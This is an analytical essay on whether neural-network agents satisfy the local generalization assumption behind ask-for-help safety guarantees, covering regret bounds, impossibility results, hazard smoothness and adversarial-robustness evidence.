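# Do neural-network agents satisfy local generalization of catastrophe risk?

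## Asking for help to avoid catastrophe, and the local generalization assumption

Local generalization is, roughly, the assumption that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Two recent proofs in the mathematical theory of safe machine learning use this assumption to show that a learning agent (a program that observes its situation, acts, and improves with experience) can avoid irreparable errors while needing less and less supervision. Most learning agents today are neural networks, so the practical value of these proofs depends on whether the assumption is plausible for neural networks.

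The conference paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) introduced the local generalization assumption and proved a guarantee for an agent whose only goal is to stay safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2026, extended the guarantee to an agent that must also earn reward.

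In both papers, a catastrophe is an irreparable error, meaning that no later good behaviour can make up for it. Examples include loss of control over AI systems and attacks on critical infrastructure, but also smaller events such as a serious medical error or a robotic car crash.

### Why trial and error fails

Online learning is the branch of learning theory in which an agent must perform well while it is still learning. The usual measure is regret, the gap between the reward the agent collects and the reward some reference policy (a fixed rule for choosing actions) would have collected. A typical theorem guarantees that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The algorithms behind such theorems more or less try every behaviour and keep what works, which is fine as long as the agent can recover from anything it tries.

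In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show what goes wrong otherwise. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other leads to Hell, where reward is low forever. The agent can't tell from the starting state which is which. If it ignores an untried action, it might miss Heaven, but if it tries the action, it might end up in Hell. It can only learn where an action leads by taking it, and by then it is too late to choose again, so no algorithm can guarantee high reward in this problem.

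Most of the literature makes assumptions that rule out the problem. Some authors reset the agent to the start at regular intervals, and some assume that every state is reachable from every other. A less obvious way to avoid the problem is to compare the agent with the reference policy only on the states the agent reaches. Under that definition, an agent in Hell is a success because all actions there are equally bad, so any action it picks is optimal. The journal paper instead runs the agent and the reference policy separately from the same start. If the reference policy goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1, which is close to the maximum.

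Another way to avoid catastrophe is to let the agent ask for help. Kosoy (2019) and Maillard and colleagues (2019) proved regret guarantees for agents with outside help, but they assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time can ask about all of them. That assumption fails for a doctor, who never sees exactly the same X-ray twice. An agent with infinitely many possible states has to apply what it learned in one state to others, and it needs an assumption that justifies doing so.

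### The model

At each time step t = 1, 2, …, T, the agent observes a state s_t and chooses an action a_t from a finite set. Before acting, it may query a mentor, who shows the action they would take in that state. The mentor's policy is πᵐ, so πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in state s. The mentor could be a human doctor overseeing an AI surgeon or a backup driver in an autonomous car.

The payoff μ_t(s, a) is a number between 0 and 1: the probability that action a in state s avoids catastrophe at step t, given that no catastrophe has happened before. (The subscript matters only because the risks may change over time, and it can often go.) The hazard function is the same thing turned round, h(s, a) = 1 − μ(s, a), the probability that the action causes a catastrophe. By the chain rule of probability, the agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product

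μ_1(s_1, a_1) × μ_2(s_2, a_2) × … × μ_T(s_T, a_T).

Nobody has to assume that the risks at different steps are independent, because each factor already takes earlier survival for granted.

The agent never observes μ. In the real world, we learn whether a catastrophe occurred, and perhaps that one nearly did, but never that its probability was 0.3%. All of the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, which show an action without saying how risky it is.

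Regret in this model compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states. The multiplicative version is the logarithm of the mentor's product minus the logarithm of the agent's. The additive version sums μ_t(s_t, πᵐ(s_t)) − μ_t(s_t, a_t) over all steps, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as the total irreversible damage.

The usual goal, an average regret that goes to zero, is much too weak when the objective is a product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. If an agent runs a risk of 1/√T at every step and its mentor runs none, the agent's average regret goes to zero as the time horizon T grows. But for T = 10,000 the risk is 1% per step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Both papers therefore use a stronger criterion, called subconstant regret, which requires the *total* regret to go to zero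 as T grows. This is possible even though damage only accumulates, because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful at every step when T is larger. The number of queries must also grow more slowly than T, since otherwise the agent could ask every time.

The agent's performance is measured against its mentor's, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. The conference paper requires only that the mentor's payoff stay above some positive minimum. Plaut and colleagues think, however, that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

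### Lipschitz continuity and local generalization

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for all inputs x and x',

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ L‖x − x'‖,

where ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the inputs. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. It works as a speed limit. A function with L = 2 can change by at most 0.2 when its input moves by 0.1, and a function that jumps has no finite L at all.

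Local generalization looks similar but limits something else. States are points in n-dimensional space, and the assumption is that some L > 0 exists such that, for all states s and s',

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s'))| ≤ L‖s − s'‖.

Local generalization means that if the agent is in state s and takes the action the mentor would take in s', instead of the one the mentor would take in s, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between the two states.

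Both papers use spots on X-rays as their example, to which I add invented numbers here. Suppose the state is the size of the spot in millimetres and L = 0.02 per millimetre. The mentor once saw a 3.0 mm spot and left it alone. The agent now faces a 3.1 mm spot, for which the mentor would order a biopsy, with a 0.999 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The states are 0.1 mm apart, so leaving this spot alone can lower that chance by at most 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, to 0.997. For a 13 mm spot, the same calculation allows a loss of 0.2. At a distance of 50 mm, the allowed loss reaches 1 and the assumption gives no protection.

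Both terms on the left have the same first argument, s, so the assumption compares two actions in one state rather than the danger of two states. If the mentor takes the same action in s and s', the left side is zero and the inequality holds trivially, even if s is far more dangerous than s'.

Lipschitz continuity of the payoff does imply local generalization if the mentor is optimal, that is, if πᵐ(s) is always the safest action available in s. Plaut and colleagues prove this in the conference paper, with constant 2L, and the argument takes three steps:

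1. The mentor's action for s' is at most L‖s − s'‖ less safe in s than it is in s', because the payoff is Lipschitz.
2. In s' that action is at least as safe as πᵐ(s), because the mentor is optimal in s'.
3. The action πᵐ(s) is at most L‖s − s'‖ less safe in s' than in s, again because the payoff is Lipschitz.

Together, these give μ(s, πᵐ(s')) ≥ μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − 2L‖s − s'‖. We also have μ(s, πᵐ(s')) ≤ μ(s, πᵐ(s)), since no action in s is better than the optimal one.

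Local generalization is an assumption about the payoff and the mentor together. Suppose there are two actions, one safe in every state and the other fatal in every state. Each action's payoff is constant, and therefore perfectly smooth. But if the mentor takes the safe action in s and mistakenly takes the fatal one in a very close state s', the left side of the inequality is 1 and the right side is nearly 0, so the assumption fails. Conversely, a mentor who takes the same action everywhere satisfies local generalization in any world, however abruptly the risks change between states.

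Local generalization may fail when risk jumps at a threshold, for example if every spot above 3 mm is dangerous and the encoding treats size as a single number. The answer in both papers is that the state can be any encoding of the situation, and a better one would place the 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart because the two cases are not similar. The agent doesn't need to have this encoding explicitly or know L. It only has to be able to compute the distance from the current state to the nearest of certain earlier states.

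This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy but does not remove the difficulty. The agent has to compute distances in the encoding for which the inequality holds, and in the conference paper Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs measure such distances. L also means little without the units of the state space. Doubling every coordinate halves L, but it also doubles the distances between states, so familiar neighbours within a given distance become correspondingly rarer.

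### The ask-for-help rule

The algorithm has two parts. One is an ordinary learning algorithm, written Γ, which performs well when nothing irreparable can happen. The other is a check on each action Γ proposes. The agent takes the action only if the mentor has shown the same action in a state within distance ε (the familiarity threshold) of the current one, and otherwise asks for help. In the journal paper's notation, the procedure is as follows.

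1. Begin with an empty record X, which will hold pairs of a state and the mentor's action in it.
2. At step t, observe the state s_t.
3. Reconstruct the history as Γ would have lived it: the past states, the actions that Γ proposed, and the mentor's answers to those queries that Γ itself wanted to make.
4. Feed this simulated history to Γ and draw two things from it, a query decision q̃_t (does Γ want to ask, for its own learning?) and a proposed action ã_t.
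5. Look through X for pairs whose action is ã_t, and find the one whose state is nearest to s_t. If X holds no such pair, the distance counts as infinite.
6. If that distance is greater than ε, query the mentor, take the mentor's action πᵐ(s_t), and add the pair (s_t, πᵐ(s_t)) to X.
7. If the distance is ε or less, take the proposed action ã_t. Query the mentor only if q̃_t is 1; the answer goes to Γ for later steps and does not enter X.

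At the first step X is empty, so the agent always begins by asking.

Step 5 considers only pairs with the *same action*, so whether a state counts as familiar depends on the proposed action. Suppose ε = 0.2 mm and X holds two pairs: a 3 mm spot that the mentor left alone and a 6 mm spot for which the mentor ordered a biopsy. The agent then encounters a 3.1 mm spot. If Γ proposes to leave it alone, a matching pair lies 0.1 mm away and the agent goes ahead. If Γ proposes a biopsy, the nearest biopsy in the record is 2.9 mm away, so the agent asks for help, although it has seen a spot almost exactly like this one.

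The journal paper gives a concrete version of Γ for two actions. The agent holds a finite list of candidate policies, each with a weight, and draws its proposal from their weighted vote. At each step it queries the mentor to learn with a small fixed probability k/T. After such a query, the weight of every candidate that disagreed with the mentor falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) relative to the candidates that agreed. Over time the vote comes to resemble the mentor's choices.

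### What a mistake costs

A mistake is a proposal by Γ that differs from the mentor's action. At a step without a mistake, the agent takes the mentor's action in every branch and loses nothing.

At a step with a mistake there are two cases. If the check fails, the agent asks, takes the mentor's action, and again loses nothing. If the check passes, X contains a state s' within distance ε of s_t in which the mentor took precisely the proposed action, so ã_t = πᵐ(s'). Substitute this into the local generalization inequality:

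μ_t(s_t, ã_t) = μ_t(s_t, πᵐ(s')) ≥ μ_t(s_t, πᵐ(s_t)) − L‖s_t − s'‖ ≥ μ_t(s_t, πᵐ(s_t)) − Lε.

One mistake therefore costs at most Lε. If Γ makes at most R mistakes in expectation, the additive regret is at most LεR. (The multiplicative regret is at most LεR/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff that can occur, provided it is above zero.)

With the invented numbers from before, L = 0.02 per millimetre and ε = 0.1 mm, each mistake lowers the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002. Fifty mistakes therefore leave that chance at most 0.1, or ten percentage points, below the mentor's on the same states. Without the check, any one of the fifty could have made catastrophe certain. The check limits the damage from each error without making Γ more accurate, and that limit holds only because of local generalization.

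A smaller ε makes mistakes less harmful but queries more frequent. If the check triggers queries in two states where Γ proposed the right action and the mentor's action is the same, those states must lie more than ε apart, since otherwise the earlier state would have been a match in the record for the later one. This spacing limits such queries to the order of (D/ε)ⁿ for each mentor action, where D is the diameter of the region the agent visits. The packing argument does not cover queries that follow a wrong proposal, because these can occur right next to an earlier one, but there are at most R of them in expectation. Γ also makes k queries of its own.

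### The final bounds, and what else they assume

Everything now depends on how k and ε grow or shrink with T. In the journal paper Plaut and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). With that k, and ignoring factors that do not matter yet, Γ makes about T/k = T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, more and more as T grows. But ε shrinks faster than the mistakes accumulate, and the product comes out as

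additive regret: on the order of L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

mentor queries: on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ]),

where d measures how hard the mentor's policy is to learn, σ measures how spread out the inputs are, and E[Dⁿ] is the expected value of Dⁿ. For a one-dimensional state space the powers of T are −1/4 and 3/4. With T = 100 million, and leaving aside constants, logarithms and the bracketed terms, this means a total regret near 0.01 and a query at about one step in a hundred. For large n the exponents are far less kind, as the authors acknowledge.

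The conference paper gives a similar result with a slightly different tradeoff between regret and queries. Regret is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T, and the number of queries is on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T. The conference paper writes the threshold as ε^(1/n), while the journal paper writes it as ε.

The journal paper then uses the safety bound to derive a guarantee about reward. Because the agent never sees μ, its behaviour cannot depend on μ, and a single run satisfies the safety bound for every payoff function that obeys local generalization. The paper uses this fact to show that the agent's states do not drift far from those the mentor would have reached, and then that the average gap in reward per step goes to zero. This result requires a stronger form of the assumption, in which local generalization holds for the whole distribution over next states. The distribution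 after πᵐ(s) and the distribution after πᵐ(s'), both starting from s, may differ by at most L‖s − s'‖ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any event. This condition is strict in a deterministic world, because if the two actions lead to different next states, the distance is 1 however alike those states are, and s and s' must lie at least 1/L apart.

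Both papers also require the mentor's policy to come from a known policy class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. There are two alternatives.

- The class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of two actions. In this case the inputs must also be σ-smooth: no region of the state space may be more than 1/σ times as likely as it is under some fixed baseline distribution.
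- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on even the best learner when some policy in the class is right every time. In this case an adversary may choose the inputs freely, and the terms in 1/σ drop out of the bounds.

The second alternative puts a stricter condition on the class. It excludes threshold rules on a line ("biopsy everything above x millimetres") because their Littlestone dimension is infinite, even though their VC dimension is 1.

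The guarantee also assumes, less obviously, that the agent observes the state completely and computes distances without error. In the journal paper, Plaut and colleagues liken error-free distances to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They describe the algorithm as not ready for practical use, partly because computing the list of candidate policies takes a lot of computation. The theorems concern any agent that follows the rule, so how a neural network would fit into the guarantee is a separate question.

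### Two impossibility results

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. In the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections and choose the safe action for each one independently. Both actions are perfectly safe at the borders between sections, but the wrong one becomes more dangerous towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Local generalization holds throughout, yet the agent learns nothing about one section by querying in another. If there are enough sections, an agent whose number of queries grows more slowly than T leaves most of them unexplored and guesses wrong there about half the time. Each error adds little regret, but there are so many that in the worst case the total grows without limit. Even with a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's chance of survival goes to zero. The agent fails because the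 mentor's policy is too irregular to belong to any learnable class.

The other result keeps the learnable policy class but drops local generalization. States are again drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The mentor takes action 1 inside one interval unknown to the agent and action 0 everywhere else. Policies of this form are very simple, with VC dimension 2. Any departure from the mentor's action now causes catastrophe, so μ is 1 if the agent matches the mentor and 0 otherwise.

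Suppose the agent runs for a million steps with 10,000 queries, and the line is divided into 100,000 sections. The queries reach at most a tenth of the sections, so with probability of at least 90% the agent never asks inside the secret section. About ten of the million inputs will still fall there. If the agent plays action 0 wherever it has not asked, it dies at the first of these inputs. If it tries action 1 in an unexplored section, it has almost certainly picked the wrong section and dies there. The agent's chance of survival is therefore about 10% at best. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case this chance goes to zero as the number of steps T grows, for every algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T.

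Local generalization fails in this world at the two edges of the secret section. Two states on either side of an edge can be arbitrarily close, while the mentor's action from one is fatal in the other, so no finite L satisfies the inequality. Near the edges, the agent therefore can't rely on its record of nearby safe actions to judge whether an action is safe. The theorem does not rule out replacing local generalization with another assumption. Plaut and colleagues mention Bayesian inference over possible worlds as an alternative. They had set it aside because the computations become intractable in complex environments, but they think it would be premature to abandon it.

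## Smooth hazards and smooth policies are different properties

The claim that risk is smooth for a neural-network agent is ambiguous, because it may concern any of three functions.

- The hazard function h(s, a), the risk of action a in state s, is a fact about the world, and retraining the network leaves it unchanged.
- The learned policy π gives the action that the trained network chooses in each state. It is a fact about the network, and an engineer can study it without knowing which actions are dangerous.
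- The policy hazard h(s, π(s)) gives the risk of letting the network act unchecked in state s. It depends on both the world and the network.

Here, a function is smooth if it has a small Lipschitz constant, and rough if its constant is very large or doesn't exist. (This is unrelated to the σ-smooth inputs in the theorems.) Local generalization involves the hazard function and the mentor's actions, but not the learned policy. An erratic network is therefore not evidence against local generalization, nor is a smooth hazard function evidence that the network is safe.

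### How steep the policy hazard can be

Suppose first that actions are continuous, like steering angles or drug doses. Let A be the most the hazard can change per unit of distance between states with the action fixed. Let B be the most it can change per unit of distance between actions with the state fixed. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the learned policy.

To compare the policy hazard in two states s and s', add and subtract h(s', π(s)), the risk of taking in s' the action that the network chose for s:

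|h(s, π(s)) − h(s', π(s'))| ≤ |h(s, π(s)) − h(s', π(s))| + |h(s', π(s)) − h(s', π(s'))|.

Only the state changes in the first term on the right, so that term is at most A‖s − s'‖. Only the action changes in the second term, so that term is at most B‖π(s) − π(s')‖, which is at most BK‖s − s'‖. The policy hazard therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most A + BK.

For example, a car's state might be its distance in metres from the lane centre, and its action a steering angle in degrees. With invented values of A = 0.01 per metre, B = 0.002 per degree and K = 5 degrees per metre, the bound A + BK is 0.02 per metre, so a 10 cm drift changes the risk by at most 0.002. If another network on the same road has K = 1000, the bound is 2.01 per metre and allows the same drift to change the risk by up to about 0.2.

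A + BK is only an upper bound, and under a good policy the hazard may vary much less. If the danger depends on where the car ends up, and the network always steers it back to the centre, then the effects of state and action cancel and the policy hazard is the same everywhere. A large K may also be harmless if the network jumps between equally safe actions. So a large K removes a guarantee of safety but doesn't show that the agent is dangerous. K is the only one of the three constants that researchers can estimate from the network alone.

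### Discrete actions

Plaut and colleagues prove their results for a finite set of actions, for which K has no obvious meaning. A network choosing among finitely many actions typically scores each one and takes the one with the highest score. The scores may vary smoothly, but the choice stays constant over a region of states and then switches. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives a minimal example, in which a classifier that separates two points by the plane halfway between them has no Lipschitz constant, even though both points are as far from the boundary as possible.

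Inside a region where the network always takes action a, the policy hazard is h(s, a), with a slope of at most A. At the border with a region where it takes action b, the policy hazard jumps by |h(s, a) − h(s, b)|. If a car switches from gentle to firm braking where both are safe, this jump is close to zero. If it switches from braking to accelerating in front of a pedestrian, the risk can go from almost 0 to almost 1 over an arbitrarily small change in state.

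If each action's hazard has a slope of at most A, a policy that always takes the safest action has no jumps in its policy hazard, because it switches only where two actions are equally safe. Its policy hazard also has a slope of at most A. If a network instead switches at a distance m from a state where the two actions tie, the jump is at most 2Am, because each action's hazard can change by at most Am over that distance. Small errors about where to switch therefore cause only small jumps, but the bound is of little use if the network also switches far from any tie.

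Some agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that the network computes. The policy hazard is then an average over actions, and it varies smoothly if the hazard and the probabilities do. Only this average is smooth, though, and an agent that takes a fatal action with probability 0.5 still dies half the time.

### The four combinations

The car with K = 5 has both a smooth hazard and a smooth policy. Its policy hazard can't rise quickly, so every safe state has nearly safe states around it.

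Smoothness limits how fast the risk changes between states, but it does not limit how high the risk is. Suppose an anaesthesia machine gives every patient the same dose, and that dose kills everyone. The policy is constant, so K = 0. The policy hazard is 1 for every patient, so its Lipschitz constant is also 0, the lowest possible value. We can infer from smoothness that a state is safe only if we already know that a nearby state is safe. In the ask-for-help rule, the mentor's earlier answers provide these known safe states.

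Suppose the risk of an anaesthetic rises by 0.002 per milligram. A network gives one patient 10 mg and another 110 mg, although their records differ only in the last decimal of a blood value. The policy hazard jumps by 0.2, even though the risk of any fixed dose is nearly the same for both patients. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change a network's output sharply, show that trained networks can behave like this.

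A policy can be smooth even when the hazard is not. If a robot on a flat roof takes steps whose length is proportional to a distance reading, the step length varies smoothly with the reading. But a step that ends a centimetre before the edge is safe, and one that ends a centimetre beyond it causes a fall. Because the risk jumps at the edge, no finite B exists, and A + BK gives no bound however small K is.

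The hazard and the policy can both be rough. When a driverless train approaches a signal that changes from green to red, the hazard of driving on jumps, and a good policy switches from driving to braking. The policy hazard stays low because the two jumps coincide. A smoother policy might roll through the red light at half speed. Similarly, in the second impossibility theorem of Plaut and colleagues, the hazard jumps at both edges of the secret interval, and the mentor's action jumps with it.

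### Why many hazards are smooth

The proof by Plaut and colleagues that local generalization holds with constant 2L needs a payoff with Lipschitz constant L and a mentor who always takes the safest action. If the mentor's action may instead be up to δ less safe than the best one available, the second step of that proof loses a further δ:

μ(s, πᵐ(s')) ≥ μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − δ − 2L‖s − s'‖.

In the other direction, πᵐ(s') can't be more than δ safer in s than the mentor's own action there.

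The factor 2 is necessary. Suppose the risk of leaving a spot on an X-ray alone rises by 0.01 per millimetre of the spot's size, the risk of a biopsy falls by 0.01 per millimetre, and the two risks are equal at 3 mm. An optimal mentor leaves a spot just under 3 mm alone. Leaving a 5 mm spot alone is 0.04 riskier than a biopsy. The spots differ by about 2 mm, so the extra risk grows by 0.02 per millimetre, twice the slope of either risk curve.

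With an imperfect mentor, the loss of δ does not shrink as the states get closer, so the strict assumption can fail. One mistake by the ask-for-help agent may then add 2Lε + δ to the total regret. If δ is 0.001, fifty mistakes can add 0.05, however small the familiarity threshold ε is. The proofs allow the number of mistakes to grow with the time horizon, so they no longer guarantee that the total regret goes to zero.

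The Lipschitz property itself is plausible for many physical risks, because noise blurs sharp thresholds. Suppose a catastrophe happens exactly when some quantity exceeds a threshold c. The agent's state gives the value s, but the quantity that decides the outcome is s + τZ, where Z is a standard normal random variable and τ is the size of the noise. The noise might come from wind, friction or variation between patients. Then

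h(s) = P(s + τZ > c) = Φ((s − c)/τ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope of h is the height of the normal bell curve at (s − c)/τ, divided by τ. The bell curve peaks at 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so the slope is at most about 0.4/τ. A step has become a curve.

The limit holds in any number of dimensions and for a dangerous region of any shape, provided the noise is normal with standard deviation τ in every direction. The slope in a direction u is the average of u·Z over all outcomes, counting those outside the dangerous region as zero, divided by τ. This average is largest, again about 0.4, when the region contains exactly the outcomes with u·Z > 0.

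The resulting constant can still be too large to be useful. With τ = 0.5 mm, the risk of leaving a spot alone may rise by up to 0.8 per millimetre. If the guarantee has to rely on that figure, the familiarity threshold must be 0.00125 mm to keep the added risk from one mistake below 0.001. Hardly any two spots would match that closely, so the agent would ask almost every time.

Local generalization may add far less risk than this worst case based on L if the mentor is cautious and switches actions well below the threshold. Suppose a biopsy carries a risk of 0.001 for a spot of any size. An optimal mentor orders one as soon as leaving the spot alone is riskier than that, about 1.5 mm below the threshold, where the risk curve is still nearly flat. If an agent leaves a spot alone because the mentor left alone one up to 0.1 mm smaller, it adds less than 0.001 to the risk.

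### How far apart differently labelled images are

The hazard function of an irreparable error is hard to measure, but image classification offers a related measurement. If the right action depends on what an image shows, the distance between images with different labels indicates how quickly the right action can change.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in four standard datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared these distances with the usual attack size, the largest pixel change experimenters allow when trying to fool a classifier.

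| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

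The figures exclude a few bad images. In SVHN, for example, Yang and colleagues removed three of 73,257 images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture. In all four datasets, the remaining distances are at least three times the attack size.

Yang and colleagues also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every image correctly, even after any change of size up to r. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. For an unaltered image, the right class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A change of size r moves each score by at most 1, so no wrong class can score lower than the right one. Near the data, the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r, which is about 9.4 for the CIFAR-10 training images.

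This is evidence for smoothness in the world, but it has limits that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They measured samples rather than the underlying distribution, and standard datasets are clean. Dogs that look like cats may well exist, but they mostly don't appear in these datasets. Such rare, ambiguous cases hardly affect average accuracy, but a single one can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

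Later work found true class boundaries much closer to the images than these distances suggest. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. In a small study, they showed participants attacked images that had fooled their best model. They estimated that people would classify only about 90% of all attacked images correctly, because roughly a tenth no longer fitted their original label. So an image that people would label differently can lie within 0.031 of a photograph, even though the nearest differently labelled photograph in the dataset is about 0.2 away. Whether this matters to an agent depends on whether it will encounter such images.

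Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, dispute that labels are certain. A photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. They used estimates of this uncertainty to calculate a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a proof shows that the classifier is right and stays right under all such changes. The best method they cite had reached 62.84% in 2023. The ceiling is hard to reconcile with the best model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which kept 74% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks with changes four times as large. Surviving attacks is weaker evidence than a proof, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other, but both can be right only if the attacks missed many weaknesses.

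Uncertain labels weaken the claim that classes are cleanly separated, but they can make hazards smooth. If the probability that an image shows a dog changes gradually between "cat" and "dog", then the risk of treating the animal as a cat also changes gradually.

### Separated classes do not make a smooth network

The classifier in the proof by Yang and colleagues depends on the location of every possible member of each class. A network has to learn from examples, and Prach and Lampert (2024) showed in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that learning to be robust from examples can be far harder than learning to be accurate.

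For a million training examples, the construction uses inputs with 27 coordinates. The first 26 are each +1 or −1 at random, and the correct label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. A learner that uses only this sign is always right on unaltered inputs, but a tiny change to the input can erase that sign. A robust learner has to learn the arbitrary function instead, which has about 67 million possible inputs, from a million examples. A robust and accurate classifier exists for every such function, but on average over the functions, no learning algorithm gets more than 51% of inputs right when an adversary can make the tiny change.

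Real images have a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert found that a classifier can reach good accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images using only directions in which the images barely vary. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical image classifiers performed well above chance even when they could use only features too fragile to survive pixel changes of 4/255 or, in a second test, 8/255. A diagnostic network could therefore rely on fragile patterns even if the patient's risk changes only gradually with the size of a spot.

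More data helps, but perhaps not enough. Prach and Lampert prove that if some classifier is robust to changes of size δ in every coordinate, then with 37 × (1/δ)ⁿ training examples, copying the label of the nearest one gives 99% robust accuracy for changes of size δ/2. Here n is the number of coordinates, each between 0 and 1. For δ = 0.1 and ten coordinates, that is 370 billion examples. The bound on the ask-for-help agent's queries grows with n in the same way.

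Network size may be a further obstacle. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, may have to be exponentially large to reach high robust accuracy, even when the classes are well separated and a flat boundary divides them.

### Where hazards jump

In the X-ray example, local generalization may fail if the risk jumps at 3 mm, but Plaut and colleagues think that 3.0 mm and 3.1 mm spots probably carry similar risks if their density, location and other features are similar. A guideline to biopsy every spot above 3 mm is a more likely source of a jump. It makes the mentor's policy change abruptly at the cutoff, but the hazard can still be smooth. The guideline does little harm if the cutoff is near the size at which the two actions are equally safe.

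Rules can also make the hazard itself jump. Suppose a hospital calls back patients with spots above 3 mm for a second scan and never sees the others again. Leaving a spot alone is then much more dangerous at 2.9 mm than at 3.1 mm, although the biology is almost the same.

The better encoding that Plaut and colleagues appeal to in such cases always exists. One way to build it is to add a coordinate to the state that is 0 if the mentor would leave the spot alone and 1 if the mentor would order a biopsy. States with different mentor actions are then at least 1 apart, and payoffs can't differ by more than 1, so local generalization holds with L = 1 in any world. But an agent that can compute distances in this encoding already has access to the mentor's answer and doesn't need to ask.

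The assumption therefore has content only if the agent can measure the relevant distances without knowing the answer in advance. Plaut and colleagues argue that recognizing unfamiliar states is easier than constructing a full encoding. This is plausible for states that look unusual, but a 3.1 mm spot does not, and the agent could not infer a threshold at 3 mm from the spot's rarity.

Software is a harder case than medicine because a one-character difference between states can make a harmless command do irreparable damage. Suppose a cleanup script lists the files it would delete when its configuration file sets `dry_run=1`, but permanently deletes them when the file sets `dry_run=0`. A mentor might run the script in the first case and refuse in the second.

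Noise does not blur this threshold, because computers are built to keep bits from flipping accidentally. If the agent is unsure whether a backup exists, the risk of running the script might be, say, 0.3 instead of 1, but it would still jump from 0 to 0.3 between the two settings.

If distance is the number of characters that differ, local generalization technically holds with L = 1, since different texts are at least one character apart. But the guarantee is useless. If the familiarity threshold is below one character, the agent accepts only texts identical to ones the mentor has already seen. If the threshold is one character or more, the agent may copy the command from the harmless case to the fatal one.

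Zhang and Sun mention the reverse case, in which removing one unimportant word, such as "just", from a spam email can change a classifier's verdict even though the email is still spam. The correct label is smooth under this edit but the classifier's verdict is not. Making the classifier less sensitive to small edits would therefore help, whereas in the cleanup script example the same insensitivity would destroy the files.

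A useful measure of distance for text would have to give no weight to "just" and substantial weight to `dry_run`. *OCCAM* (2024), a method for assigning each image to a classifier that takes little compute and is likely to label it correctly, relies on images with different labels being well separated. It identifies choosing a numerical representation that preserves this separation as the main challenge in extending the method to tasks such as sentiment analysis, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. A language model's internal representation may well separate the two settings of a common option like `dry_run`, but it is less clear that it would do so for an option that appears only in one company's scripts.

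## What two safety guarantees require of the neural network

An agent that follows the ask-for-help rule has a total regret of at most LεR, where R is an upper limit on the expected number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove this without requiring the learned policy to vary smoothly between states. Besides limiting its own queries, the learning algorithm Γ must make each proposal independently of the mentor's answer at that step, and must keep its expected number of mistakes below R for every way of generating states that the theorem permits. A neural network whose choices flip back and forth between neighbouring states can therefore serve as Γ, provided it doesn't disagree with the mentor too often.

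In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) proved a different guarantee, for an agent that has no mentor and can only run a fixed policy or do nothing. They assume that the reward from running that policy varies gradually with the input. A network that changes its action abruptly can violate this assumption even if the reward for each action varies gradually.

### A braking example

Suppose a car's state is a single number between 0 and 1 that measures how clear the road ahead is. The mentor has shown "brake" at 0.50 and "accelerate" at 0.90, and the familiarity threshold ε is 0.05. At 0.51 the network proposes to accelerate, although the mentor would brake. The nearest state in which the mentor accelerated is 0.39 away, so the agent asks for help and brakes.

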